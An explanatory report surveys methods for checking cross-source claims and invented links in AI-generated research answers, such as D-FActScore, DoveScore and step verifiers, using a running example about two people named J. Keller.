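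*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares research reports on the same question and checks selected claims that could affect the comparison. The judge model is told that several pieces of evidence may jointly support a claim, but is also told "do not infer missing premises". A source that supports only one component of a claim counts as partial support. These instructions come closest to the definition of joint support, because they allow the resignation claim and identify the problem with the fine claim, which depends on the missing premise that the two Kellers are the same person.

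The instruction doesn't specify which assumptions any reader would make and which need evidence, so the judge has to decide. A very strict judge might reject even the resignation claim, because it depends on C's report still being accurate in March 2024.

Wu and colleagues also require one verdict on whether the original citations support the claim and another on whether the claim is correct given all the evidence found. If someone later proved that the two Kellers are the same person, only the second verdict on the claim about the fine would change.

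In one example, a report on removing alcohol from wine described the operating temperatures of a device called a spinning cone column, but cited a study of a different process, GoLo, which has no moving parts and runs under other conditions. The rule caught this mismatch, and the report's score on that criterion fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

The researchers chose this example after the fact, so it doesn't show how often such checks succeed. Across 80 pairs of reports, their system agreed with the human preference 69 times, whether or not it received feedback from the checks. That test measures how well the system chooses the better report, though, and a check can correct a false link without changing which report is better.

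*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses conclusions that have no citation of their own. A model sorts every claim in a research report into one of six types. The system checks claims that have a citation or depend on one elsewhere in the report. It doesn't check summaries of the report's structure, claims that need no citation, or claims it can't find a source for.

For a sentence s without its own citation, the system looks for earlier sentences on which it depends and takes over their citations. If C(s) is the set of citations in s, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the sources to check are

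V(s) = C(s) ∪ the citations of every sentence in R(s).

This suits cross-source claims well. An answer might report the resignation with a link to A and the ownership with a link to C, then draw the conclusion about the Orrin group without a link. If the system finds both earlier sentences, it collects A and C. But it then gives the checker one page at a time, with an instruction to be extremely strict, and neither page supports the conclusion on its own.

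The conclusion may also go unchecked. Han and colleagues write that statements derived within a report need no external evidence, but their instructions for sorting claims do not exempt a report's conclusions. Whether the resignation claim is checked therefore depends on how the sorting model resolves this contradiction. That model reached an F1 score of 79 out of 100 in deciding which claims to check. F1 combines the share of the model's selections that were right with the share of relevant claims it found.

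Exempting derived statements from checking is reasonable if the derivation is sound, but the system doesn't test whether it is. The motive claim ("He resigned because of the investigation") could pass as the report's own interpretation. Han and colleagues also count exempt claims towards the amount of valid information in a report, so an unchecked invented link could raise the report's score.

### The Keller claims under each rule

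None of these researchers used the Keller example. The results below come from applying their rules by hand, assuming a careful judge that doesn't merge the two Kellers.

| Rule | Resignation claim, citing A and C | Fine claim, citing A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Each source separately (Fan and colleagues) | Partial support twice, average 0 | Partial support twice, average 0 |
| ALCE citation recall | Passes | Fails |
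| ALCE citation precision | Both citations count | Neither counts |
| Single documents, then pairs (Mishra and colleagues) | Passes, and would pass with only one of the two links | Fails |
| Joint evidence without missing premises (Wu and colleagues) | Supported | Partial support |
| Sorting by claim type, then one page at a time (Han and colleagues) | Fails, or escapes checking | Fails, or escapes checking |

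The two rules that check one source at a time can't tell the claims apart. Better models won't fix this, because telling them apart requires looking at how the sources relate to each other. The rules that join evidence do separate the claims, but a checker that treats the Kellers as one person would turn most of the failures in the last column into passes. Such errors should become rarer as checkers improve, so joined evidence is the better basis for judging cross-source claims. For now, its scores are least reliable when only a shared name connects the sources.

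### The cost of long inputs

Joining sources makes the text longer, and a checker can read only a limited amount at once. *ALiiCE* describes a case in which the joined passages exceeded the entailment model's limit, so the model might have lost evidence or focused on the wrong parts. If C comes last and is cut off, the checker in effect reads only A, and the resignation claim fails the check. Recent language models accept much longer texts, but processing long texts still costs money.

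The leave-one-out test multiplies the reading. Suppose a sentence cites n pages of equal length. The checker may have to read all n together, then each of the n alone, and then n joined texts with one page missing, each n − 1 pages long. In total, that is

n + n + n(n − 1) = n(n + 1) pages.

For a sentence with five citations, this comes to 30 pages, compared with five if the checker reads each source once.

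Separate checking can also save money, because a checker can read a page once and judge many claims that cite it. When Han and colleagues grouped 20 claims in this way, the cost per thousand claims fell from $12.84 to $3.46. Giving the checker only the most relevant extracts of each page reduced it to $0.95. The F1 score rose from 87 to 92 with grouping and fell back to 87 with extracts. Claims that depend on different combinations of pages are harder to group. Extracts are also risky for these claims, because they may omit the passage that links the sources if it shares few words with the claim.

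Those F1 scores are a poor measure of how well a checker catches unsupported claims, because the human-labelled sample contained 82 supported claims and only 5 unsupported ones. A checker that accepted everything would have been right 94 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the chosen setup. Han and colleagues recognised the imbalance and added false claims, which they made by negating true ones or changing their numbers. On this set, the checker was right in 88 percent of cases. That result may not apply to invented links, because their details all match the sources, whereas a wrong number contradicts the source directly.

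A developer can avoid much of the computation by checking each source alone first and joining the sources only for sentences that no single source supports. As long as the sources don't contradict each other, this should in principle give the same results as joining them for every sentence, since a sentence that follows from one source still follows when others are added. The remaining sentences are either valid cross-source claims or unsupported, and the checker has to read the sources together to tell which.

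## Why do fact-by-fact checks miss a false connection between true facts?

Many automatic checks split an answer into short statements and judge each one separately. A false connection can pass because it often lies between the statements, in a pronoun, in the order of the sentences or in a word such as "therefore". Researchers have tried to fix this by grouping facts about the same person, checking the order of events and rewriting each statement so that it makes sense alone. These fixes work best when the text states the connection rather than only suggesting it.

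### Splitting an answer into atomic claims

The best-known version of the method comes from *FActScore* (2023). A long answer usually mixes right and wrong information, so one verdict on the whole of it reveals little. A model therefore splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each, and a checker compares each claim with a trusted source such as Wikipedia. For an answer with n atomic claims,

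FActScore = (number of claims that the source supports) / n.

An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 90 percent. The score doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

Researchers still build checkers this way because a checker that judges a whole response at once can miss a single error surrounded by correct text, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out. But the score depends on strong assumptions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

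Suppose a model has read the Keller sources and writes: "J. Keller was finance director of Marlow Shipping. He resigned in March 2024. In June he received a fine for insider trading." Splitting this and replacing the pronouns gives three claims:

- J. Keller was finance director of Marlow Shipping.
- J. Keller resigned in March 2024.
- J. Keller received a fine for insider trading in June 2024.

Source A supports the first two claims and Source B supports the third, so the paragraph scores 100 percent on a fact-by-fact check. Yet readers will take it to mean that Marlow's former director received the fine, which the sources don't establish.

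This may look like a paradox, because if sources entail several statements, they also entail all of them together. But the paragraph contains more than its pieces do. Let R(x) mean that x is a J. Keller who resigned, F(x) that x is a J. Keller who received a fine, and ∃x that there is some person x. The sources establish

∃x R(x) and ∃x F(x),

whereas the paragraph asserts

∃x (R(x) and F(x)).

The word "he" made one person out of two, and the splitting removed it before the checker could object.

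The order of sentences can also suggest a false connection. Suppose an AI writes, "J. Keller received a fine for insider trading. J. Keller resigned as finance director of Marlow Shipping." Most readers will assume that the resignation came after the fine, although it came three months earlier. Neither sentence gives a date, so each passes the check. If the AI instead writes, "J. Keller broke the rules on insider trading and therefore resigned", the result depends on how the splitter divides the sentence. If it keeps only the two halves, the "therefore" is lost. If it also writes out "J. Keller resigned because of insider trading", the checker can reject that claim, but the score still falls only to two out of three.

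These errors can occur even when a summary copies whole sentences from a single document. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems made entirely from extracts of news articles. About 30 percent were misleading or unclear. According to one article, climbers leave thousands of pounds of rubbish on Mount Everest, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to collect it. One summary left out the sentence about rubbish, so the team appeared to be going because most climbers fail to reach the top. Most of the problems were milder, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to. Pronouns and similar words referred to the wrong thing in 3.9 percent of the summaries, and 1.1 percent falsely connected passages.

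### Biographies of people who share a name

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, were the first to show clearly that language models readily produce such paragraphs and that FActScore gives them high scores. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they retrieved five passages and told a model to write an accurate biography from them, with citations.

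When asked about Dick Hanley, Llama-2-13b-chat described an American swimmer who was born in 1936 and died in 1970 at Stanford University Hospital. But the swimmer died in 2022, and the Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was a football coach born in 1894. One of the two men's Wikipedia pages supports each claim in the biography, so the biography scores 100 percent on FActScore. Citations don't solve the problem either, since each sentence can link to a page that supports it.

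Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, adds two steps between splitting and checking. The evaluator first groups the claims that a reader without other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page alone:

D-FActScore = (number of claims that the page for their own group supports) / n.

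The Hanley biography forms one group, which matches the swimmer. The details about the coach no longer count, and the score falls to 67 percent.

Annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 |

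Chiang and Lee summarise the gap for open models as more than 10 percent, but in this table only Llama's is that large. The change in ranking between Llama and Tulu is more revealing. Llama scores higher on FActScore because it copies accurately from the passages, but lower on D-FActScore because it is worse at keeping people apart. Each Llama biography appeared to describe one person but combined facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. These models are old, and newer ones probably confuse namesakes less often. But however capable the models are, a measure would mislead developers if it ranked a model that copies accurately above one that keeps people apart.

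Under D-FActScore, the Keller paragraph would form one group matching Source A, and the claim about the fine would fail the check. But the method needs a separate page for each person, which Wikipedia provides and search results often don't. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student with a LinkedIn profile and several pages of publications under the same name. An evaluator would have to match those pages to the student before checking any facts.

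An evaluator who checks claims about a person only against pages about that person could also reject valid inferences. Source C establishes that Orrin owns Marlow but never mentions Keller, so the evaluator would exclude it and reject the statement that Keller left a company in the Orrin group.

### True events in the wrong order

D-FActScore doesn't cover false causal links. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that a sentence could attribute Tokyo's population to the height of Mount Fuji and still consist of two true facts. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested a related error, in which a text reports real events in an order that changes what seems to have caused what. In its opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she leaves him and later goes out with John. If the text reports the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked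 the violence.

The MontageLie test collection starts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events in chronological order, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new account one event at a time, and was told to treat each event as happening after everything already in the text. The share of event pairs in the wrong order ranged from 80 to 90 percent in the easiest versions to only 5 to 15 percent in the hardest. Two people checked 200 of these accounts and found that nearly all kept the original events intact but changed the meaning.

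An evaluator then scored the correct and false accounts. The measure of success, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct account scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

| Evaluator | What it checks | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text at once | 64.2% |
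| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims and the order of events | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected, since shuffling leaves the atomic claims unchanged. No existing evaluator reached 65 percent. A model that reads the whole text can detect the changed order, but GPT-4o-mini often didn't. It is a small model from 2024, so this result doesn't show how well the best current models would do.

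DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own repair. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as an octopus having three hearts, for which order is irrelevant. It then calculates the share of events that are correct (E), the share of descriptive facts that are correct (D), and an order score (O), which is 1 minus the share of pairs of correct events that are in the wrong order. If α is the proportion of all the facts that are events,

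DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D.

DoveScore outperforms the best earlier method that checks a text in pieces by 8.6 percentage points, and FActScore by 14.8. It outperforms the same model reading the whole text by only 1 point, and did slightly worse than that model on the hardest accounts.

DoveScore's formula helps explain why subtle reorderings remain difficult to detect. If an account of five true events swaps two neighbouring ones, one pair out of ten is in the wrong order, so O is 0.9 and the account scores 0.9. An account in the right order with one wrong event out of five scores only 0.8, even if the error is trivial. The swap lowers the score less, though it may have turned a cause into an effect, because DoveScore measures how much of the order is wrong regardless of whether the misplaced events are connected.

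### Putting the context back

Another repair is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "He received a fine" becomes "J. Keller, the former finance director of Marlow Shipping, received a fine." The claim now includes the connection, so a careful checker can see that B doesn't support it. This works only if the rewritten claim keeps what the paragraph conveys about who "he" is. Replacing "he" with just "J. Keller" leaves the connection out again.

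Adding context works against the purpose of splitting. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of an answer that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Plain splitting separates the true claim that he was a director from the false one about the 1930s. If a rewriter then adds context, every claim mentions the 1930s and is false. Adding context before splitting causes the opposite problem, because true background such as "Tarantino is an American filmmaker" is repeated for each sentence and inflates the score.

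Depending on the choice, the average score on the same set of biographies ranged from 33 percent with plain splitting to 61.5 percent when Wanner and colleagues added context first and used their own method of checking. Some of this variation may come from the checker, a small model with 7 billion parameters, but scores from different versions of the method aren't comparable.

*Molecular Facts* (2024) recommends adding just enough context to identify the person, as a compromise. This made checking more precise for people who share a name. DnDScore instead gives the checker a short and a longer version of each claim, and tells it to judge the short one and use the longer one only as context. Wanner and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The longer version of "He began his wrestling career" wrongly gives him another wrestler's real name,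 but DnDScore accepts the short claim.

Using the context without checking it is fair to the short claim, but it can miss invented links. In the Keller paragraph, the short claim would be "He received a fine", and the context would identify him as Marlow's former director. A checker could accept the claim without testing that identification, and the false identity would pass unless it was also listed as a separate claim.

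Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose testing whether missing context matters by checking a claim with and without all its available context and comparing the verdicts. Sometimes both versions pass, but on different evidence. "Miller has been described as an architect" might find support on a page about a John Miller who designs buildings, when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller as the architect of President Trump's immigration policies. In their tests of four ways of extracting claims, 7 to 10 percent of cases were ones where both versions passed but the evidence for the shorter claim didn't support the full one. Not all of these cases are necessarily mistaken identities, but a system that reports only the share of supported claims would miss all of them.

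Their own system, Claimify, discards a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning. The share of sentences it discarded as ambiguous varied with the language model but was at most 5.4 percent. It also puts context that it has inferred in square brackets, so that a person can see what it added. Claimify should keep the sentence with "he" in the Keller paragraph, because readers would agree on whom "he" means, and the checker would then get the unsupported claim. An unsupported claim in a vaguer answer might be missed, because nobody checks the sentences that Claimify discards.

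*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), a more recent attempt, keeps the context attached but scores it separately. It represents each claim as a basic fact with optional labels for details such as time, place, cause or sequence. "Keller resigned in March 2024 because of the investigation" becomes a resignation with a date and a cause, and the checker can mark the cause alone as unsupported. This is the most useful format for finding an invented motive, but it is less useful as a score, because the sentence still gets two out of three even though the part that fails is the accusation. Better splitting can't remove this problem as long as every piece counts equally.

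### Links that a text only suggests

Suppose an AI writes, "J. Keller resigned in March. J. Keller received a fine in June." No pronoun or "therefore" links the sentences, so even a better tool for splitting text into claims would find no connection to extract. Each sentence follows from the sources, and so does the pair when read literally.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that checking only the literal meaning of a text is the wrong test. They address systems that translate a text into logical formulas and accept whatever follows from true premises. People routinely infer more than what logically follows. From "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her", most readers conclude that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before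 the fight, the sentence misleads them, even though both halves are true and "and" in logic does not specify an order.

A valid inference can mislead even when it draws on only one fact. If tariffs for France will go up by 10 percent, it follows that they will go up for France or some other European countries. But readers will infer that other countries may be affected, and there is no evidence for that. It also follows that a rise for France is "possible", which readers take to mean that it is uncertain.

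Their remedy is to have a language model list the conclusions people would probably draw from a claim and check those as well. The claim's score falls with each conclusion that doesn't follow. For the two Keller sentences, the list would presumably include "they are the same person" and "the two events are connected", and both would fail. If the answer added that the sources don't show whether this is the same Keller, readers would have less reason to draw either conclusion. The remedy can tell a suggestive answer from a careful one with the same facts, which checking the atomic claims can't do.

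Chan and colleagues argue their case without an experiment, and some of their examples are sentences that hardly anyone would write. They also acknowledge that the model may list conclusions that no reader would draw. There is some evidence that models can do the first step, predicting what readers will conclude. In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) compared what public messages encouraged readers to believe with what the evidence justified. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could often identify the likely interpretation from the claim and a little context, but had more trouble identifying how the message misled. A model that can predict a reader's conclusion may also still accept that conclusion itself, and Hu and colleagues found that models often accept rumours suggested by true posts.

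### Should a writer answer for an implied link?

In cases of defamation by implication, courts in the United States have had to consider whether writers or readers are responsible for a false impression created by true statements. Virginia CLE's *7.8 Defamation by Implication* (2022) describes one such case that reached the Tennessee Supreme Court. A newspaper reported that a woman came home, found her husband with another woman and shot her. The report suggested an affair, but left out that the two were at a neighbourhood meeting with several other people, including the other woman's husband. The court held that the false implication could support a claim.

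The Iowa Supreme Court accepted that true statements can defame by implication in an opinion by Justice Larson (2007), in *Todd M. Stevens Vs. Iowa Newspapers, Inc., Susan Harman And Erik Brooks*. An editor had written that a sports columnist "rarely attended events upon which he wrote columns", which was true because he attended about 18 percent of them. The editor knew, but didn't mention, that professional standards didn't require columnists to attend. The columnist argued that readers would think he made things up. The court sent this part of the case to trial, reasoning that otherwise a publisher could arrange true statements to do as much damage as false ones. The definition it adopted covers both placing facts side by side to imply a defamatory connection and leaving facts out.

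Other states are more cautious. In New York, the language must also "affirmatively suggest that the author intends or endorses the inference", according to the ruling quoted by the New York Appellate Digest. MediaLawLetter's *Washington Court of Appeals Rejects Defamation by Implication* (2010) reports that a Washington appeals court refused that year to recognise defamation through the juxtaposition of true statements. The worry behind such limits is reasonable, because publishers would find it hard to print two true facts about the same person if they were liable for every conclusion a reader might draw.

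A current lawsuit shows how much joining statements can change their meaning. Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026) reports that President Trump is suing the BBC over a documentary with a 12-second clip that combined parts of a speech from nearly 55 minutes apart. The words were Trump's own, but his complaint is about how they were edited together. On 10 November 2026 a federal judge allowed the defamation claim to continue, without deciding whether it will succeed.

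The New York test is a useful starting point for AI answers because it examines the language. A model's intentions are hard to establish, but anyone can see whether its answer contains a "he", a "therefore" or a heading such as "Signs of fraud". Such words assert the connection rather than just suggest it, so a checker should treat them as part of the claim.

Facts that are only placed side by side need a more lenient rule, because leaving one out can make an answer less useful. It seems fair to count an implied link as an error if most readers would infer it, the sources don't support it and the answer does nothing to correct it. This standard is stricter than the law in New York or Washington. But a court can order a publisher to pay damages, which can deter people from reporting true facts, whereas a model can usually meet the stricter standard by adding one sentence.

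## Does checking each step of the reasoning work better?

Checking each step can expose an invented link that a fact-by-fact check misses, because the model has to write the connection down as its own step. In tests with five language models, a separate verifier that checked each step raised the share of correct answers by 8.8 percentage points. The tests measured only whether the answers were right, so it is less clear how many invented links the verifier prevented.

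### Chains for the Keller claims

A developer can require a model to back every cross-source claim with a chain of steps. Each step either reports one fact from one source or draws one conclusion from earlier steps, so a checker only has to judge one small step at a time. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on training models step by step, points out that reasoning over retrieved documents requires checking the evidence as well as the logic.

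The idea goes back to entailment trees. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) presented EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees for school science questions. A tree starts from known facts, combines them into intermediate conclusions and ends with the answer. A tree is valid if the statements directly beneath each conclusion entail that conclusion, by the looser standard of entailment. The annotators also tried to write out everything a young child would need to know, which took about 20 minutes per question.

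A chain for the resignation claim needs four steps.

| Step | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | J. Keller, finance director of Marlow Shipping, resigned in March 2024. | Source A |
| 2 | Orrin Holdings has wholly owned Marlow Shipping since 2019. | Source C |
| 3 | Marlow belonged to the Orrin group in March 2024. | Step 2 |
| 4 | A finance director in the Orrin group resigned in March 2024. | Steps 1 and 3 |

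The chain for the fine claim starts with A's report of the resignation and B's report of the fine. To reach "Marlow's former director was fined", it also needs the premise that the two Kellers are the same person, which A and B don't support. If that premise is true, the conclusion follows. *Entailer* (2022), an early system for building such chains, scored whether a premise is true separately from whether the premises entail the conclusion. Separate scores are useful here because the only problem is an unsupported premise.

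The motive claim fails at the same point and at two later steps, one placing an investigation before the resignation and the other making the investigation its cause.

A model can go straight from the two reports to the conclusion without writing out the step that connects them. The checker then has to notice that the step is missing, which is probably harder than rejecting a bad step that is written out.

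Longer chains also give a checker more chances to be wrong. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes between accepting incorrect reasoning and rejecting correct reasoning. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 20 percent of invalid steps and wrongly rejects 5 percent of valid ones, and its errors are independent. A four-step chain with one invalid step then passes about 17 percent of the time (0.95³ × 0.2). A valid four-step chain passes about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴), but a valid ten-step chain passes only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Splitting the reasoning into more steps therefore leads to more valid conclusions being rejected, unless the checker very rarely rejects a valid step.

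### Correct answers from faulty steps

Checking only the final answer misses many faulty steps. In *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026) had people examine 500 runs of a search agent on each of the three question collections that Lee and Lim used. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, 80 percent were free of errors on HotpotQA, 56 percent on MuSiQue and 45 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In the rest, the agent had usually stated something without evidence or drawn it from an irrelevant document.

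Models don't find these errors reliably. When Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, at least 80 percent of the errors it flagged were real, but it found only 32 to 62 percent of all errors, depending on the agent and the collection. Their system, GraphRail, uses a model to turn the question, the documents and the reasoning into triples, each made up of two entities and the relation between them. A program then compares the triples for similarity. GraphRail found at least 85 percent of the errors in every setting.

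GraphRail also raised many false alarms. On HotpotQA, between 48 and 66 percent of its alarms were right. About 55 percent of the examined runs on that collection contained an error, so flagging every run would be right 55 percent of the time. For the same agent, GraphRail's alarms were right 56 to 58 percent of the time. If the two figures describe the same runs, its alarms were hardly more accurate than flagging every run.

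### A verifier that works while the model writes

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks each step before the model writes the next one, so that later steps don't build on an early error. (Another, older fact-checking method is also called SAFE.) At each step, the answering model may take one fact from one passage, make one comparison, calculation or inference from earlier steps, or give the final answer. Each reasoning step must correspond to a single triple, such as (Orrin Holdings, wholly owns, Marlow Shipping).

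The verifier is a separate model. If q is the question, P the passages and s₁ to sₜ the steps so far, it returns

F(q, P, s₁, …, sₜ) = (yₜ, dₜ, gₜ),

where yₜ is the verdict on the latest step, dₜ explains any error, and gₜ is guidance on what to write instead or next. The answering model gets up to three attempts to repair a step.

The verifier sorts errors into four types. The last column applies them to the Keller sources.

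| Error type | What is wrong with the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | It repeats an earlier step, wanders off the question or adds nothing | Reporting the resignation twice |
| Attribution | The passages don't contain the stated fact or they contradict it, or the step skips or overlooks a necessary link | "According to B, Marlow's former director received a fine" |
| Logical | The conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps | "The two Kellers are therefore the same person" |
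| Final answer | The chain doesn't lead to the answer given | Naming Marlow when the question asks for a date |

To train the verifier, Kwon and colleagues needed chains they knew to be right or wrong. They had a large model extract triples from the relevant passages of existing test questions, merge different names for the same thing, and look for a path to the correct answer. This produced 3,900 sound chains. The large model then inserted known types of error into such chains, producing 7,600 faulty examples, each with an explanation and a correction. After a first round of training, the researchers looked for mistakes the verifier kept making, such as confusing similar names, and added 848 examples of them.

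One of their cases closely resembles the Keller problem. The question was whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The answering model placed Lake Eden in New York because one passage described a place there called Eden. When asked to check its own step, the model accepted it. The verifier rejected it and cited another passage, which places Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada.

The main test used 1,000 questions from each of the same three collections, with ten passages per question. Five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions. Exact match is the share of answers with the same wording as the reference answer. Accuracy is the share that a language model judged to have the same meaning as the reference answer.

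| Method | Exact match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 48.9% | 76.7% |
| The model checks its own steps | 52.4% | 75.2% |
| Separate verifier | 61.5% | 85.6% |

The verifier improved accuracy by 8.8 points compared with no checking. Compared with whichever alternative worked better for each model, it improved accuracy by 4.9 to 11.1 points.

Self-checking made accuracy slightly worse. One question was about the population of Arizona's second largest city in 1900. A passage gave the figure for Tucson, the right city, but the model's check led it to look for Phoenix's population instead. The passages had no figure for Phoenix, so the check recommended using external sources, and the model gave a number that appeared in none of the passages. A checker that shares the answering model's misreading can reinforce it.

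Self-checking raised exact match by 3.5 points even though accuracy fell. Exact match evidently depends on wording as well as correctness, so the verifier's rise in exact match from 52.4 to 61.5 percent is weaker evidence of better reasoning than its gain in accuracy.

### How much of the gain comes from catching invented links?

Invented links are probably only part of what checking each step catches. Of the errors the verifier flagged, 64 percent were procedural, such as repeating a fact or going off topic. These can derail an answer, but they aren't invented links.

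The verifier also helped by giving the answering model guidance on what to do. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 66.6 percent without checking, 77.9 percent when the verifier only explained errors, and 85.4 percent when it only gave guidance. A verifier trained on these collections has learned how to work through their questions, so some of its benefit would probably disappear if a developer used it only to accept or reject finished claims.

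The test questions were also favourable, because Kwon and colleagues removed every question for which their procedure found no verifiable chain. This excluded 3 to 14 percent of the items, depending on the collection and on whether they came from its training or validation part. Some of the removed questions contained invented links. One asked where the painter of an allegory of Isabella d'Este's coronation had died. The painter was Lorenzo Costa the Elder, but the chain behind the reference answer used a passage about his grandson, Lorenzo Costa the Younger. Another depended on Lauren Bacall's marriage to Humphrey Bogart, but the passages established only that they had starred in a radio series together.

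The procedure also removed at least one valid question, which only required comparing the birth dates of two film directors, both given in the passages. The 3 to 14 percent is therefore the share of questions that the procedure couldn't verify, and the share without a valid chain must be somewhat lower.

All the remaining questions had an answer in the passages, so the main test didn't show whether the verifier would stop a model from answering when the sources don't settle the question. In a smaller experiment that came closer to testing this, the researchers removed one necessary passage and trained the verifier to recognise the gap and write a search query. Accuracy averaged 45 percent with the incomplete passages and 86 percent after the search. For the claim about the fine, searching for the fined Keller's employer would be much more useful than reasoning again from A and B.

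Stronger models gained less. On 300 questions, accuracy rose from 85.0 to 88.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7 to 90.0 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. Each gain is about ten questions, so chance could explain much of it.

### Requiring one post that establishes the claim

Hu and colleagues found that models often accept rumours suggested by truthful posts. They built the Grounded Monitor, which checks whether any single post establishes the claim, without relying on a chain of reasoning. For example, an accurate official notice establishes that an airport has closed, but posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers only make the closure plausible.

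GPT-4.1-mini labels each post as establishing the claim, making it plausible, counting against it or being irrelevant. For a feed of n posts, let g be the number that establish the claim, a the number that make it plausible and u the number that count against it. The monitor measures how strongly the feed promotes the claim with

salience = (g + a − u) / (n/2, rounded up),

limited to values between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if salience is at least 0.5 and g is 0. The model judging the claim then receives a warning that the posts are merely consistent with it, and may answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false".

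The test used 158 rumours and 80 true claims, with feeds written in the same way for both. A decision counted as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. With the real names, the monitor improved the decisions of all four models by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. With replaced names and newly generated feeds, the gains were 5.6 to 13.7 points.

These gains are less impressive given that a model that accepted no claims would score 66 percent, since it would be right about all 158 rumours and wrong about all 80 true claims. With the monitor and fictional names, the four models scored between 68 and 77 percent, and each scored lower with the real names. The test also added the warning and the "uncertain" option together, so we can't tell how much the option alone would have helped.

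The monitor's rule works poorly for cross-source claims. If a post needs another post to complete the argument, it counts only as making the claim plausible, even if the two together prove it. Given Sources A, B and C as a feed, the monitor would label A and C as making the resignation claim plausible and B as irrelevant. Salience would be 2/2, or 1, and no post would establish the claim, so the alarm would sound. The fine claim would presumably get the same result from A and B.

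The monitor could even pass the invented link and reject the valid inference. The classifier may use earlier posts to work out whom a later post refers to. If it decided that "J. Keller" in B was the person in A, B alone would seem to establish the claim about the fine.

Among the 80 true claims, the monitor found a post that established the claim in only 38.8 percent of the feeds. Some of the other feeds may not have supported their claims at all, even though the claims were true, but the rule can't distinguish those feeds from ones in which several posts together prove the claim. Hu and colleagues propose that a later version list the premises a conclusion needs, link each premise to its post and check the steps between them. To conclude that an aircraft descended rapidly, for example, this version would have to verify that two altitude readings belong to the same aircraft.

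### Starting from quotations

A chain of reasoning can only be as reliable as the facts it starts from. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a way of summarising several documents that ties every fact to a quotation before the summary is written. A model splits each document into atomic claims and copies the words that support each one. A program then searches the document for those words and discards the claim if it can't find them. The system groups claims from different documents that mean the same thing, and a model writes the summary from selected groups. Every sentence must end with the labels of the groups it uses, so a reader can trace it to an exact passage.

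This guarantees that there is a passage to look at, but not that the passage supports the sentence, as Guan points out. Three people judged 89 percent of the claims in the summaries fully supported by the quoted words, compared with 68 percent for an ordinary model that cited whole passages. Checking a claim took 9 seconds on average instead of 31. The method costs about eight times as much to run, which is easier to justify for a medical or legal summary than for a search page.

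The system also found more of the evidence when several documents supported the same statement. Its citations covered 64 percent of the supporting sources, compared with 38 percent for an earlier method that selects passages first. Without the step that groups equivalent claims, its coverage dropped to 31 percent. Most of this evidence is repeated support, such as three articles reporting the same product recall. The resignation claim needs two different facts, which the system would keep in separate groups. The system could supply the first two steps of the chain, but it has no stage for drawing the conclusion.

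The extraction stage can also introduce errors. The model rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, and in 12 percent of a sample it added the wrong names, times or places. Such an error can put the wrong person into a chain before any reasoning begins. Keeping the original quotation beside the rewritten claim, as Guan does, at least makes it possible to compare the two later.

### What a chain can hide

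A false bridge is most harmful when it enters the chain unnoticed. Suppose a system stores A as (J. Keller, resigned from, Marlow) and B as (J. Keller, received, fine). Both triples are accurate, but they appear to share an entity even if the two Kellers are different people. A program that compares names for similarity, as GraphRail does, would find a perfect match. Kwon and colleagues' procedure for building training chains also merges names that seem to refer to the same thing, so a wrong merger there could teach the verifier to accept the link.

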